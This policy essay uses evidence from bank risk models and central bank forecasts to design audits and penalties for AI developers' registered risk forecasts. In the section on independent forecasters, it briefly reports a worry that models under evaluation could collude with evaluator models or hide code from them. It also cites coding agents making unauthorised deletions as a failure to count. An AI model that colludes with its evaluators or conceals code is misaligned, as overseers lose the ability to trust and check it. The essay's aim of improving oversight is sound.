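The model with two costs explains most of this. Reporting more risk always meant that a bank needed more capital, but the cost of this, c, varied. When a bank had plenty of capital in a calm year, c was small, while an exception was embarrassing and might lead a supervisor to ask questions, so overstating risk was the easier choice. Begley and colleagues suggest that fear of the yellow zone may partly explain the excessive caution before 2007. When capital ran short, c rose sharply, while the penalty for exceptions was months away and might never come. In Germany, a low estimate reduced the capital a bank needed for every loan, and because defaults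 depend partly on chance, it was hard to prove that any one estimate had been too low.

AI developers would probably show both patterns. An auditor can count an agent's unauthorised deletions within 90 days, so a developer that dislikes bad scores can protect itself by forecasting slightly more than it expects. For a rare disaster, a high forecast would hurt the developer on release day, while a low one would most likely never bring a penalty. The developer would also be under the most pressure to understate the risk when it most needed the release to go ahead, which is when the public would most need an honest forecast.

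The bank studies also suggest how to tell shading from ordinary error, though this takes more than one forecast. An auditor could check whether a developer's errors grow when more depends on the number, for example by comparing forecasts for a flagship release with those for a minor update. The auditor could also compare the registered figure with one that the company used privately to buy insurance or to staff its incident team. A large gap between those two figures would resemble a German bank charging a high interest rate on a loan it had reported as safe. Errors that lean one way are weaker evidence, since the flaws in OpenAI's simulation could have made most of its release-day estimates for GPT-5.4 too low without any shading.

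### Penalties in both directions

Basel's test penalises banks for too many exceptions but not for too few. It relies on the cost of capital to discourage them from overstating their risk, which didn't stop the Canadian banks. A register has a weaker deterrent, especially if it keeps forecasts sealed and so removes the drawback of giving a high number. It should therefore penalise errors in both directions, as a proper scoring rule does.

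But penalties have to allow for chance, and this leaves room for moderate shading. In the coding agent example, the forecast is 40 failures per million sessions and the audit covers 500,000. If the forecast is accurate, the auditor should expect 20 failures, and will see 30 or more about 2% of the time. If the auditor penalised only counts of 30 or more, a developer whose true rate was 50 per million would escape a penalty about four times in five. That developer would be understating its rate by 20%, the same amount that Begley and colleagues estimated for the banks. Repeated audits would eventually expose the bias. In the meantime, a penalty that rises smoothly with the error is better than one that starts at a cut-off, because a company that has already crossed a cut-off has less to lose from a larger error.

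The timing of a penalty matters as well as its size. A bank that was short of capital could understate its risk and hope to be richer by the time the penalty came. A regulator could reduce the advantage of delay by making the developer pay a deposit when it files the forecast, and returning less of it if the forecast scores poorly.

Under current Basel rules, set out in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a trading desk also loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year. The bank must then calculate that desk's capital with a standard formula. An AI regulator could similarly replace a developer's forecasts with its own more cautious figures after a run of bad misses. For failures that auditors can count, this would give the developer a lasting reason to stay accurate without an enormous fine.

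### Grading the reasoning

Chan suggests that a regulator grade the reasoning behind a prediction. This looks most valuable for rare failures, where there are too few outcomes to score. A developer that recorded a forecast of 0.5% would have to show how it reached that figure, and a reviewer could reject an estimate based on a single wording of a dangerous question.

The German experience is discouraging, because supervisors there did examine the reasoning. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor tested the model before approving it. The bank then had to validate it every year. The approved models were better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default, but the default probabilities they gave were too low. Reviewers can evidently certify a sound method without noticing that people have begun to give it more optimistic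 information.

The bias was also worse where banks had more discretion. The gap between capital requirements and actual losses was larger for banks that estimated both the probability of default and how much they would lose than for banks that estimated only the probability. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on the choices a developer is free to make, such as which conversations to sample and how to treat a count of zero. They should settle as many of these choices as possible before the developer knows how they will affect the result. OpenAI's practice of freezing its graders before release is a good example.

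Chan also proposed comparing a developer's forecasts with those of a control group whose members know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that can't forecast more accurately than this group probably doesn't understand its model very well. The comparison would also expose some shading, since a developer with far more information should not make less accurate forecasts that always err in its own favor.

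### Forecasts from someone else

An independent forecaster doesn't face the bad publicity that a high forecast could bring the developer. The German data offer a hint that independence helps. About 0.1% of the borrowers had credit ratings from outside agencies, and Behn and colleagues found weaker results for them. They suggest that banks were reluctant to understate a risk when the supervisor could compare their estimate with another. The sample is too small for this to be strong evidence.

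Changing the supervisor had a clearer effect. In 2014, the European Central Bank took over from national authorities as supervisor of the euro area's largest banks. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared loans to the same German companies from banks that moved to the new supervisor and banks that did not. Risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank must hold against a loan, rose by about seven percentage points at the banks that moved, although the loans did not turn out any worse. Under the national supervisor, large banks had reported lower risk than small ones for the same borrowers, and this gap disappeared after the change. But the new supervisor seems to have known less. For safer loans, the large banks' models became worse at identifying the borrowers who would default. An outside body that checks AI forecasts might also be tougher but less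 well informed, unless it has access to the developer's files.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving that access to AI models. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models, which could read every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would work in secure environments without outgoing network connections, so that one company's model could not leak another's secrets. Each model would estimate the probability of defined disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the estimates rose above a set level, development would pause and resume only after they had fallen for a fixed period.

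Abaluck's sample question is as specific as a good register entry: if OpenAI releases "GPT-7" before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, will an AI-assisted biological incident kill at least a million people by 1 June 2029? For the incident to count, access to the model must have been a necessary or substantial cause. Because such events are rare, he would test the forecasters on more frequent outcomes, such as release dates and the scores of unreleased models.

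Language models may not be good enough forecasters yet. In Abaluck's analysis of a public forecasting benchmark, the best models had become about as accurate as the median member of the public but were still less accurate than proven superforecasters. He therefore wants human superforecasters to supplement the models until they catch up. Neither the models nor the humans in his comparison had inside information, and access to it might help the models a good deal.

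The developer would no longer make the forecast, but it could still shade the evidence behind it. A company that wanted a low forecast could keep its worst findings out of the files, or avoid running tests that might produce them. Abaluck proposes audits to check that the files are complete and severe penalties for wilful concealment, including loss of permission to train models and criminal liability. He also worries that the models under evaluation might collude with the evaluators or hide code from them. Using several forecasters of different origins, and not telling developers which ones, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

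The pause is the weakest part of the plan. Abaluck thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a year would obviously justify action but leaves the threshold open, and any lower figure would face Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such uncertain estimates. The independent forecasts would be more useful if the register listed them beside the developer's own. If a developer recorded 0.5% and three independent forecasters with the same files said 2%, 3% and 5%, the developer would have to explain the difference before release. A court could later use the independent figures as evidence of what a reasonable developer with that information should have concluded. But they would not show what this developer believed, so its own forecast would still be necessary.

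### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a set amount, such as $1, if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. A trader who believes a developer has understated a risk can profit by buying. Abaluck would use market prices as one input to his forecasting models. He also mentions a proposal for developers to run internal markets, in which employees would receive money they had to use for trading.

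An internal prediction market could be a good way to bring out doubts like those that German loan officers seem to have kept to themselves. An engineer could bet against the official forecast without confronting a manager. But employees who own shares have far more at stake in a successful release than in a small bet, and the market's prices would probably become evidence in a lawsuit. Some employees could also influence the outcome they are betting on, for example by deciding how to classify an incident.

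Prediction markets work poorly for rare events. Suppose everyone agrees that a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening within a year, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 2 cents. Betting against the disaster means locking up 98 cents for a year to earn 2. If a safe bond pays 4%, the bet isn't worth making, and the price can stay at twenty times the true probability. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on deposits, but it would still need enough traders for each contract, and a register might have hundreds of entries. Markets therefore suit a few common failures and precursors, such as whether auditors will find more than 40 unauthorised deletions per million sessions.

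### Who counts the failures

All these remedies assume that outcomes are counted correctly. A company can also make a forecast come true by counting fewer failures, and banks did something similar for years. The losses in a VaR test should come only from positions the bank held the evening before, but many banks added other income, such as fees and commissions, which made losing days look better. A trading loss of $12 million against a VaR of $10 million is an exception, but if the bank first adds $3 million in fees, the loss falls to $9 million and no exception is recorded.

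Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, collected the annual reports of the 200 largest American and international commercial banks for 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% of the banks tested their models with the right data, which exclude fees and the results of trading during the day. Those that did had an average of 6.12 exceptions, compared with 3.18 for the whole sample. The Basel test rejected 23.5% of models when these items were excluded, but only 10.8% when they were included. Frésard and colleagues estimate that including them could reduce an average bank's capital for trading risk by 17%. Including them may also explain some of the apparent caution of banks' VaR forecasts in other studies.

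Including the additional income did not always improve a bank's results. The Spanish bank La Caixa published its results with and without it. In 2007 it had eight exceptions with clean data and three with the additional income. In 2008 it had five with clean data and nine with the additional income, because its trading during the day had become so volatile. Banks may therefore have included the income mainly because it was convenient. When American regulators proposed clean data in 2006, most of the leading banks agreed that it made more sense but said that it would be extremely burdensome.

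Basel's current rules require banks to exclude fees and commissions. If a bank can't produce its result or its VaR for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank no longer benefits from missing data.

An AI developer would have more ways than a bank has to keep failures out of its count. It could classify a deletion as something the user had wanted, leave out a group of customers whose conversations it doesn't store, or switch to a grader that misses more failures. Chan noted that a developer that runs its own tests might adjust the results to fit its predictions. An outsider should therefore draw the sample from the complete logs and grade it, and should also check hospital reports, court filings and users' complaints for failures missing from the logs.

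## What the published forecasts of central banks show

Central banks publish forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment several times a year, and anyone can compare them with official statistics. Unlike a commercial bank, a central bank doesn't have to hold more capital when it forecasts something unwelcome. It also pays no damages when a forecast turns out wrong. Its record therefore gives some idea of how well public forecasting works when the main penalty is embarrassment.

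### Independence in exchange for explanation

In 1997, Britain's elected politicians handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England. The Chancellor of the Exchequer still sets the inflation target, currently 2%, but the Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee chooses the interest rate. In return, the law requires the committee to publish a quarterly report on its decisions and on inflation, and its members give evidence to Parliament. The law doesn't specifically require a forecast, but interest rates take time to affect prices, so the committee can't easily justify today's rate without saying where it thinks inflation is heading.

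Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, argues that this openness helps make the Bank's independence legitimate. He is a former chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and wrote the review at the Bank's request. A published forecast forces policymakers to give their analysis, explain why their view has changed and account for past errors. Publishing also serves the Bank's own interests, because if companies and workers believe that inflation will return to 2%, they will set prices and wages accordingly, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

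Central banks publish forecasts in several forms.

| Forecast | What it covers | Whose view it gives | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England fan chart | Ranges for inflation, growth and unemployment over three years | The committee's | With the interest-rate decision |
| Interest-rate path of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank | The Riksbank's own future interest rate | The policymakers' | With its regular reports |
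| Fed Summary of Economic Projections | The main economic variables and the interest rate | Each policymaker's, without names | Every quarter |
| Fed staff forecast | The outlook that staff prepare for policymakers | The staff's | About five years later |

The Bank of England's fan charts date from 1996, though Bernanke's review gives the year as 1992. The Riksbank has published a forecast path for its own policy rate since 2007. In the Federal Reserve's Summary of Economic Projections, each policymaker gives the interest rate they consider appropriate, which may not be the one they expect their colleagues to choose.

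### Checking one fan chart

A fan chart shows past inflation as a line and forecast inflation as coloured bands that widen further into the future. The Bank expects inflation to fall inside the narrow central band about 30% of the time and inside the whole fan 90% of the time. It bases the fan's width on its past forecast errors. Until recently, the committee could also widen the fan, narrow it or tilt it towards the outcomes that worried the committee most.

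In August 2021, the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. For the last quarter of 2022, its central forecast was 2.6%. A reader could have drawn a rough fan around that figure from the Bank's typical error in 2015–19, which was about 0.6 percentage points at both one and two years ahead. If errors follow a bell curve, the two bands are

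central band: 2.6 ± 0.39 × 0.6, or 2.4% to 2.8%

whole fan: 2.6 ± 1.64 × 0.6, or 1.6% to 3.6%

The Bank's published fans tend to be wider because they are based on a longer history that includes the 2008 financial crisis. But inflation in that quarter was 10.8%. A symmetrical fan would have needed a typical error of 5 points just to reach that figure. It would then have run from −5.6% to 10.8%, which is too wide to be useful for setting interest rates.

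One outcome in ten should fall outside the Bank's fans, so this miss alone doesn't show that they were too narrow. An auditor would have to count outcomes across many forecasts. Of 40 quarterly forecasts, about 12 should end up in the central band and 4 outside the fan. But year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters cover overlapping periods, so one shock can push several outcomes in a row outside the fan. Ten years of these forecasts therefore provide roughly ten independent tests, and an accurate forecaster has a 35% chance that all ten outcomes will fall inside the fan. A few model releases would provide even less evidence about a developer's ranges.

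### How bad the inflation forecasts were

Bernanke's team compared several central banks' forecasts of inflation one year ahead. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated so that large misses count more.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
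| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Private forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

The private forecasters predicted the same figure as the Bank, and their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. Bernanke concluded that there was little basis for singling out the Bank for criticism.

This comparison resembles the legal test of foreseeability, because it depends on what other competent forecasters expected at the time. If several AI developers had registered forecasts for the same failure that were all far too low, a defendant could make a similar argument. But forecasters can all be wrong because they share a bad assumption. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank relied too heavily on the assumption that people would go on expecting low inflation. The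 Bank's main economic model held long-run inflation expectations at 2%. A court can find a whole industry careless, so agreement among developers should not be a complete defence.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tries to separate bad luck from bad forecasting. Bank staff reran the August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices, which accounted for about 4 points of the 8.2-point error. They attribute most of the rest to other global factors. The report also finds that after 2022, the Bank's forecasts of inflation and wages a few years ahead were repeatedly too low, and that the energy shock doesn't fully explain this. In the 2022–25 sample, forecasts two years ahead were too low by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 in 2015–19.

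The Bank's staff also compared its forecasts with a simple statistical model that predicts each variable from its own past. For inflation one year ahead, the simple model's errors were about 20% larger than the Bank's, but at two and three years there was little difference. For unemployment in the current quarter, the simple model's errors were 70% smaller, partly because the government kept extending its pandemic wage subsidies. The Bank has also overpredicted unemployment, on average, since 2015. An internal evaluation found the same problem in 2015, so publishing an error does not necessarily lead a forecaster to correct it.

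An outside evaluation, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the recent errors. In a similar comparison, OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat a simple benchmark.

### The case against fan charts

Bernanke had unusually good access for an outside reviewer. He and his team held about 60 interviews, spent three weeks at the Bank and watched staff and committee members build a forecast. He also sat in on the committee's interest-rate meetings. The most serious problem he found was outdated software and poorly maintained models. Forecast production also left staff little time to learn from the previous forecast.

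Bernanke also recommended abolishing the fan charts. The committee's adjustments to their width and tilt had little basis in data, so the charts gave a false sense of precision. Members adjusted the charts for inflation and unemployment separately, although a risk to one usually affects the other. Journalists and investors largely ignored the charts. He wanted to replace them with a record of past errors, a discussion of risks in words, and more use of scenarios. A scenario is a forecast of what would happen under a particular assumption, such as a sharp rise in energy prices. Policymakers can use one to explain why they are worried about an outcome they don't consider the most likely.

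These reasons are good if the aim is to explain an interest-rate decision, but weaker if it is to hold a forecaster to account. Readers can score a fan chart even if the committee chose its width badly, but they can't score a scenario with no probability attached or a verbal description of risk such as Anthropic's "very low". Bernanke's objection does apply to any number in a register that someone has adjusted by instinct. The remedy is to show how much of the number comes from data and how much from judgement.

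Other economists thought the review too gentle or too narrow. In *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) welcomed it but said that its diplomatic language exposed "some deep-seated failings", and they described others. Their paper appears in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell (2024), in which Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called the review a "huge missed opportunity". Aikman and Barwell (2026) listed questions that commentators thought the review had left open, including whether the committee should publish its own preferred path for interest rates and whether staff should be responsible for the forecast.

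### What the Bank has changed

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes the new system. The central forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but now a majority need only agree that it is a "reasonable baseline". The Bank has kept the fan charts for now and bases them only on past forecast errors. It describes the balance of risks in words and adds scenarios where they seem useful. Since November 2025, each committee member has had space in the minutes to explain their view.

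In January 2026, the Bank published its first error report under the new system. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method, and the Bank released the data and code so that outsiders could repeat the analysis.

War in the Middle East soon tested the new approach. The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, pointed out in *Central reservations* that none of them could be described as a central forecast. In the mildest scenario, according to Reuters (2026), inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. Inflation had already reached 3.5% by September, and by November the Bank expected about 5% by the middle of 2027. But the mild scenario assumed a fairly short energy shock, and the Bank had not said how likely that was, so nobody can say that the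 scenario was wrong.

The Bank of England had returned to a central forecast by July. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November presents a central forecast beside two scenarios, one with higher inflation and one with weaker demand. It also plots the short-term inflation forecasts from February, April and July against actual inflation, and notes that September's inflation was 0.4 percentage points higher than the July forecast. Readers therefore see the most recent errors next to the new forecast, even if they ignore the longer error reports.

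### Published forecasts that nobody quite believed

The Bank's central forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government will do only what it has announced, so it has never been simply the Bank's best guess. In February 2021, the Bank forecast high unemployment because it assumed that the government would soon end its wage subsidies, although most people expected an extension. In November 2022, markets implied higher interest rates than the committee probably expected, and largely for that reason the Bank forecast a long recession, which did not happen.

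The Bank made these assumptions because it did not want to appear to announce the government's plans. Fed staff have more freedom because their forecast stays confidential for about five years. According to Bernanke, they can assume whatever tax and spending decisions they think likely without embarrassing policymakers. This is some of the best evidence for sealing a developer's forecast for a time, because it suggests that people are franker when publication is years away.

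A developer could easily publish a forecast with a convenient assumption. Suppose it forecasts 1 dangerous reply per million if its filter works, but its engineers think there is a 5% chance that the filter will be off, in which case the rate would be 200 per million. The expected rate is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 200 ≈ 11 per million

The published figure would be accurate given its assumptions but would still understate the expected rate by a factor of 11. A register should therefore include the chance that each important assumption will hold, or a second forecast that makes no such assumption.

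### The interest-rate rises that did not come

The Riksbank's forecasts of its own interest rate have been wrong in both directions, even though they seem as if they should be much easier to get right because the Riksbank sets the rate. For several years in the 2010s, it repeatedly forecast that the rate would soon rise, but it cut the rate from 2% in 2011 to −0.5% in February 2016 and did not raise it until the end of 2018. In February 2022, it forecast no rise before the second half of 2024, but it raised the rate in April 2022.

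IREF's *Why do central bankers tend to get it wrong*, a critical commentary from a free-market think tank, reports similar errors at the Fed, whose forecasts of its own rate were too high until 2017 and too low later.

These errors don't show that either institution was insincere. The Riksbank intended to raise rates once inflation recovered, but inflation kept coming in lower than it expected. Still, a forecaster that merely moves the expected rise back by a year each time isn't learning much. Bernanke considers repeated misses in the same direction a particularly strong signal that the forecaster should rethink its view of how the economy works.

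Developers also make forecasts about themselves, for example that they will fix a flaw within a month or that they will compare their estimates with real use after the next release. A register should score these as well. If one turns out wrong, however, a victim's lawyer might present it in court as a broken promise. Central banks have largely avoided this problem. Staff at the banks that publish the path they expect their interest rates to take told Bernanke's team that people treat it as a forecast rather than a promise.

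### Forecasting to win an argument

The clearest evidence of strategic forecasting comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Up to 19 policymakers take part in its meetings, but only 12 can vote, and most presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks take turns voting. All participants submit forecasts. *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC* (Tillmann, 2011) compares the individual inflation forecasts of voters and non-voters. Non-voters who wanted higher interest rates forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who wanted lower rates forecast less. Some non-voters seem to have used their forecasts to influence their colleagues.

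Anyone who expects high inflation has a good reason to want higher rates, so a link between forecasts and preferences isn't suspicious in itself. *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017) found that members who voted for a higher rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment. Those forecasts could be entirely sincere. Tillmann's contrast between voters and non-voters is stronger evidence of insincere forecasting, since losing a vote for a year shouldn't change anyone's view of the economy.

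*Regional, Individual and Political Determinants of FOMC Members' Key Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2018) gives similar evidence from forecasts from 1992 to 2004. Regional presidents whose districts had high unemployment predicted lower inflation and higher unemployment for the whole country. This tendency was stronger when they had no vote and in the year before they came up for election.

A safety researcher who can't block a release is in a similar position to a president without a vote, and may exaggerate a risk because a high forecast is the only way to influence the decision. A manager who wants the release has an incentive to understate it. If a developer registers an average of its employees' forecasts, it should also record which employees had a say in the release, so that an auditor can compare their forecasts with those of the others.

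### Forecasts drawn towards the target

The second form of shading is a lean towards the inflation target. Charemza and Ladley (2016), in *Central banks' forecasts and their bias*, found that inflation forecasts prepared for monetary policy committees may lean this way, but found no clear evidence of it in other inflation forecasts. They explain the pattern with a model in which committee members vote using forecasts that may have been manipulated.

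*The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2024) reports a similar pattern at the European Central Bank. When inflation was above about 1.8% at the time of the forecast, the bank's predictions tended to be too low, as if it expected inflation to return to target sooner than it did. Errors in its assumptions about oil prices, exchange rates and interest rates did not fully explain this. Granziera and colleagues suggest that the bank may have been trying to manage the public's expectations.

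A more innocent explanation is that a central bank chooses the interest rate that it thinks will bring inflation back to target, usually within two years. Goodhart and Pradhan (2025) point out in *A snapshot of Central Bank (two-year) forecasting* that a bank that believes in its own policy should therefore forecast inflation close to the target for that date. Readers then learn more from the forecast about the bank's confidence in its policy than about inflation.

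An auditor can measure the pull towards a target if there are enough forecasts. Suppose a forecaster honestly expects h, the target is T, and it moves its forecast r a share s of the way towards the target:

r = h − s(h − T)

If outcomes match the honest expectation on average, the average error will be

outcome − r = [s / (1 − s)] × (r − T)

If a central bank has an inflation target of 2% and honestly expects 6%, but moves its forecast a quarter of the way towards the target, it publishes 5% and inflation turns out 1 point higher on average. The further the published forecast is from the target, the larger the average error, and the forecast is always too close to the target on average. The errors in honest forecasts don't show this pattern.

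Many developers have targets too. A company that has promised customers fewer than 10 serious failures per million sessions will find it awkward to forecast 15. Its forecasts may cluster just below 10, either because managers want reassurance or because engineers sincerely expect the last few fixes to work. A regulator couldn't tell from the formula which explanation is right, but would know to correct the forecasts upwards either way.

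### What happened when the Fed published its transcripts

Until 1993, most members of the Fed's policy committee (FOMC) did not know that staff kept transcripts of their meetings. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used computer analysis of the language to study how the discussions changed. It compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more to prove and should react more strongly to an audience.

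Hansen and colleagues found that the newer members prepared more carefully, covering more topics and citing more figures when they discussed the economy. But they became more cautious in the debate over what to do, asking fewer questions, interrupting less and sounding more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan. To weigh these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others talked about later. The newer members became more influential after the change, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

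Calomiris (2020) is less impressed. He thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and points to how rarely the Fed's governors, who work in Washington, vote against the majority. His figures give the following averages.

| Dissenting votes per year | 1957–93 | 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed governors | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Regional presidents | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The transcripts probably aren't the main cause of the collapse in dissent among governors, because the Fed published the presidents' words as well, and they went on dissenting nearly as often. The governors may have found it easier to settle matters with the chairman beforehand.

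Better preparation would be a substantial benefit for a developer. An engineer who knows that outsiders will eventually read the forecast has a reason to find out how often the filter fails. But even a five-year delay before publication did not remove the pressure to conform, so staff should submit their own estimates in writing before they meet. Otherwise, they may settle on a number everyone is comfortable with and leave their doubts unrecorded.

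### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A central bank that forecasts high inflation will usually raise interest rates to prevent it. If inflation then stays low, the forecast looks wrong even though it led the bank to prevent the inflation. An AI developer faces the same problem. Suppose it expects its coding agent to destroy users' data in 40 of every million sessions, adds a confirmation step in response, and then sees 5 failures per million. An auditor who compared 40 with 5 would penalise the developer for acting on its forecast.

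The Bank of England partly deals with this by publishing forecasts for more than one path of interest rates. The developer could likewise register two figures, 40 without the extra step and 5 with it, and the auditor would score the one that applied. This would also record how much the developer expected the precaution to help, which a court needs to know to apply the Hand formula.

A central bank has only one economy, so it has to use a model to estimate what would have happened under another policy. A developer can instead replay the same tasks through the agent with the confirmation step switched off and count the failures. The replay won't be perfect, but it could show whether 40 was a reasonable forecast without exposing users to the risk.

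Reassuring forecasts can also change what happens. If people believe a forecast of 2% inflation, they help to make it true, so a central bank can at least argue that a slightly optimistic forecast serves the public. An AI developer can't argue this, because if people believe that a coding agent almost never deletes the wrong files, some will stop making backups, and each mistake will do more damage.

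### Which practices developers could copy

Central banks and AI developers differ most in who measures the outcomes they forecast. The Office for National Statistics measures British inflation, and the Bank of England can't influence the measurement. A developer usually holds the only complete record of its model's failures. But official statistics can change after publication. Britain's statisticians do not revise the main inflation figure, but they have revised economic growth so much since the pandemic that some of the Bank's growth forecasts are closer to the first estimates than to later ones. A resolution rule should therefore specify which version of a figure applies.

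Central bank policymakers seem to shade their forecasts to win arguments or reassure the public, even though they face no damages claims. A developer facing lawsuits has a much stronger motive to do so. A central bank also has no rival that the public can switch to after an alarming forecast. Developers' forecasts will therefore probably be no more honest than central banks', at least when they are published immediately.

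The regular error report would be the easiest of the central banks' practices to adopt. The Bank introduced a new version of its main model in 2025 but still graded the forecasts it had published over the previous decade. OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-5.5 after changing its simulation. A developer should have to publish its forecast errors on a fixed date, beside those of a simple benchmark forecast, even if it has since changed its method.

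Outside review would also work well if reviewers had access like Bernanke's. METR's reviewers of Anthropic's August report worked from a single document written by Anthropic. A reviewer who had interviewed the engineers and watched the release meeting could say whether the registered number had influenced the decision. This would be expensive and intrusive, so one thorough review every few years may be more realistic than one for each model.

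The Fed's five-year delay in releasing staff forecasts would be too long for AI developers. After five years, a developer will have replaced the model many times, and California generally gives injured people only two years to sue. A one-year delay, with earlier release after a serious accident, would protect staff from headlines on launch day and still leave victims time to use the forecast. It would offer less protection from lawsuits than a five-year delay, so staff might be less frank than the Fed's.

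Scenarios are worth copying only as a supplement to probabilities. A developer could usefully describe what would happen if criminals got around its filter or if a customer gave an agent too much access. But it should also say how likely it thinks each scenario is, because otherwise it can publish three scenarios and later point to whichever came closest.

The "reasonable baseline" isn't a good model for a register. It suits a committee of nine that has to agree on where to start discussion, but a member can accept it as reasonable while privately expecting something else. A court that wants to know what a developer foresaw needs the forecasts that particular people believed, including any who disagreed.
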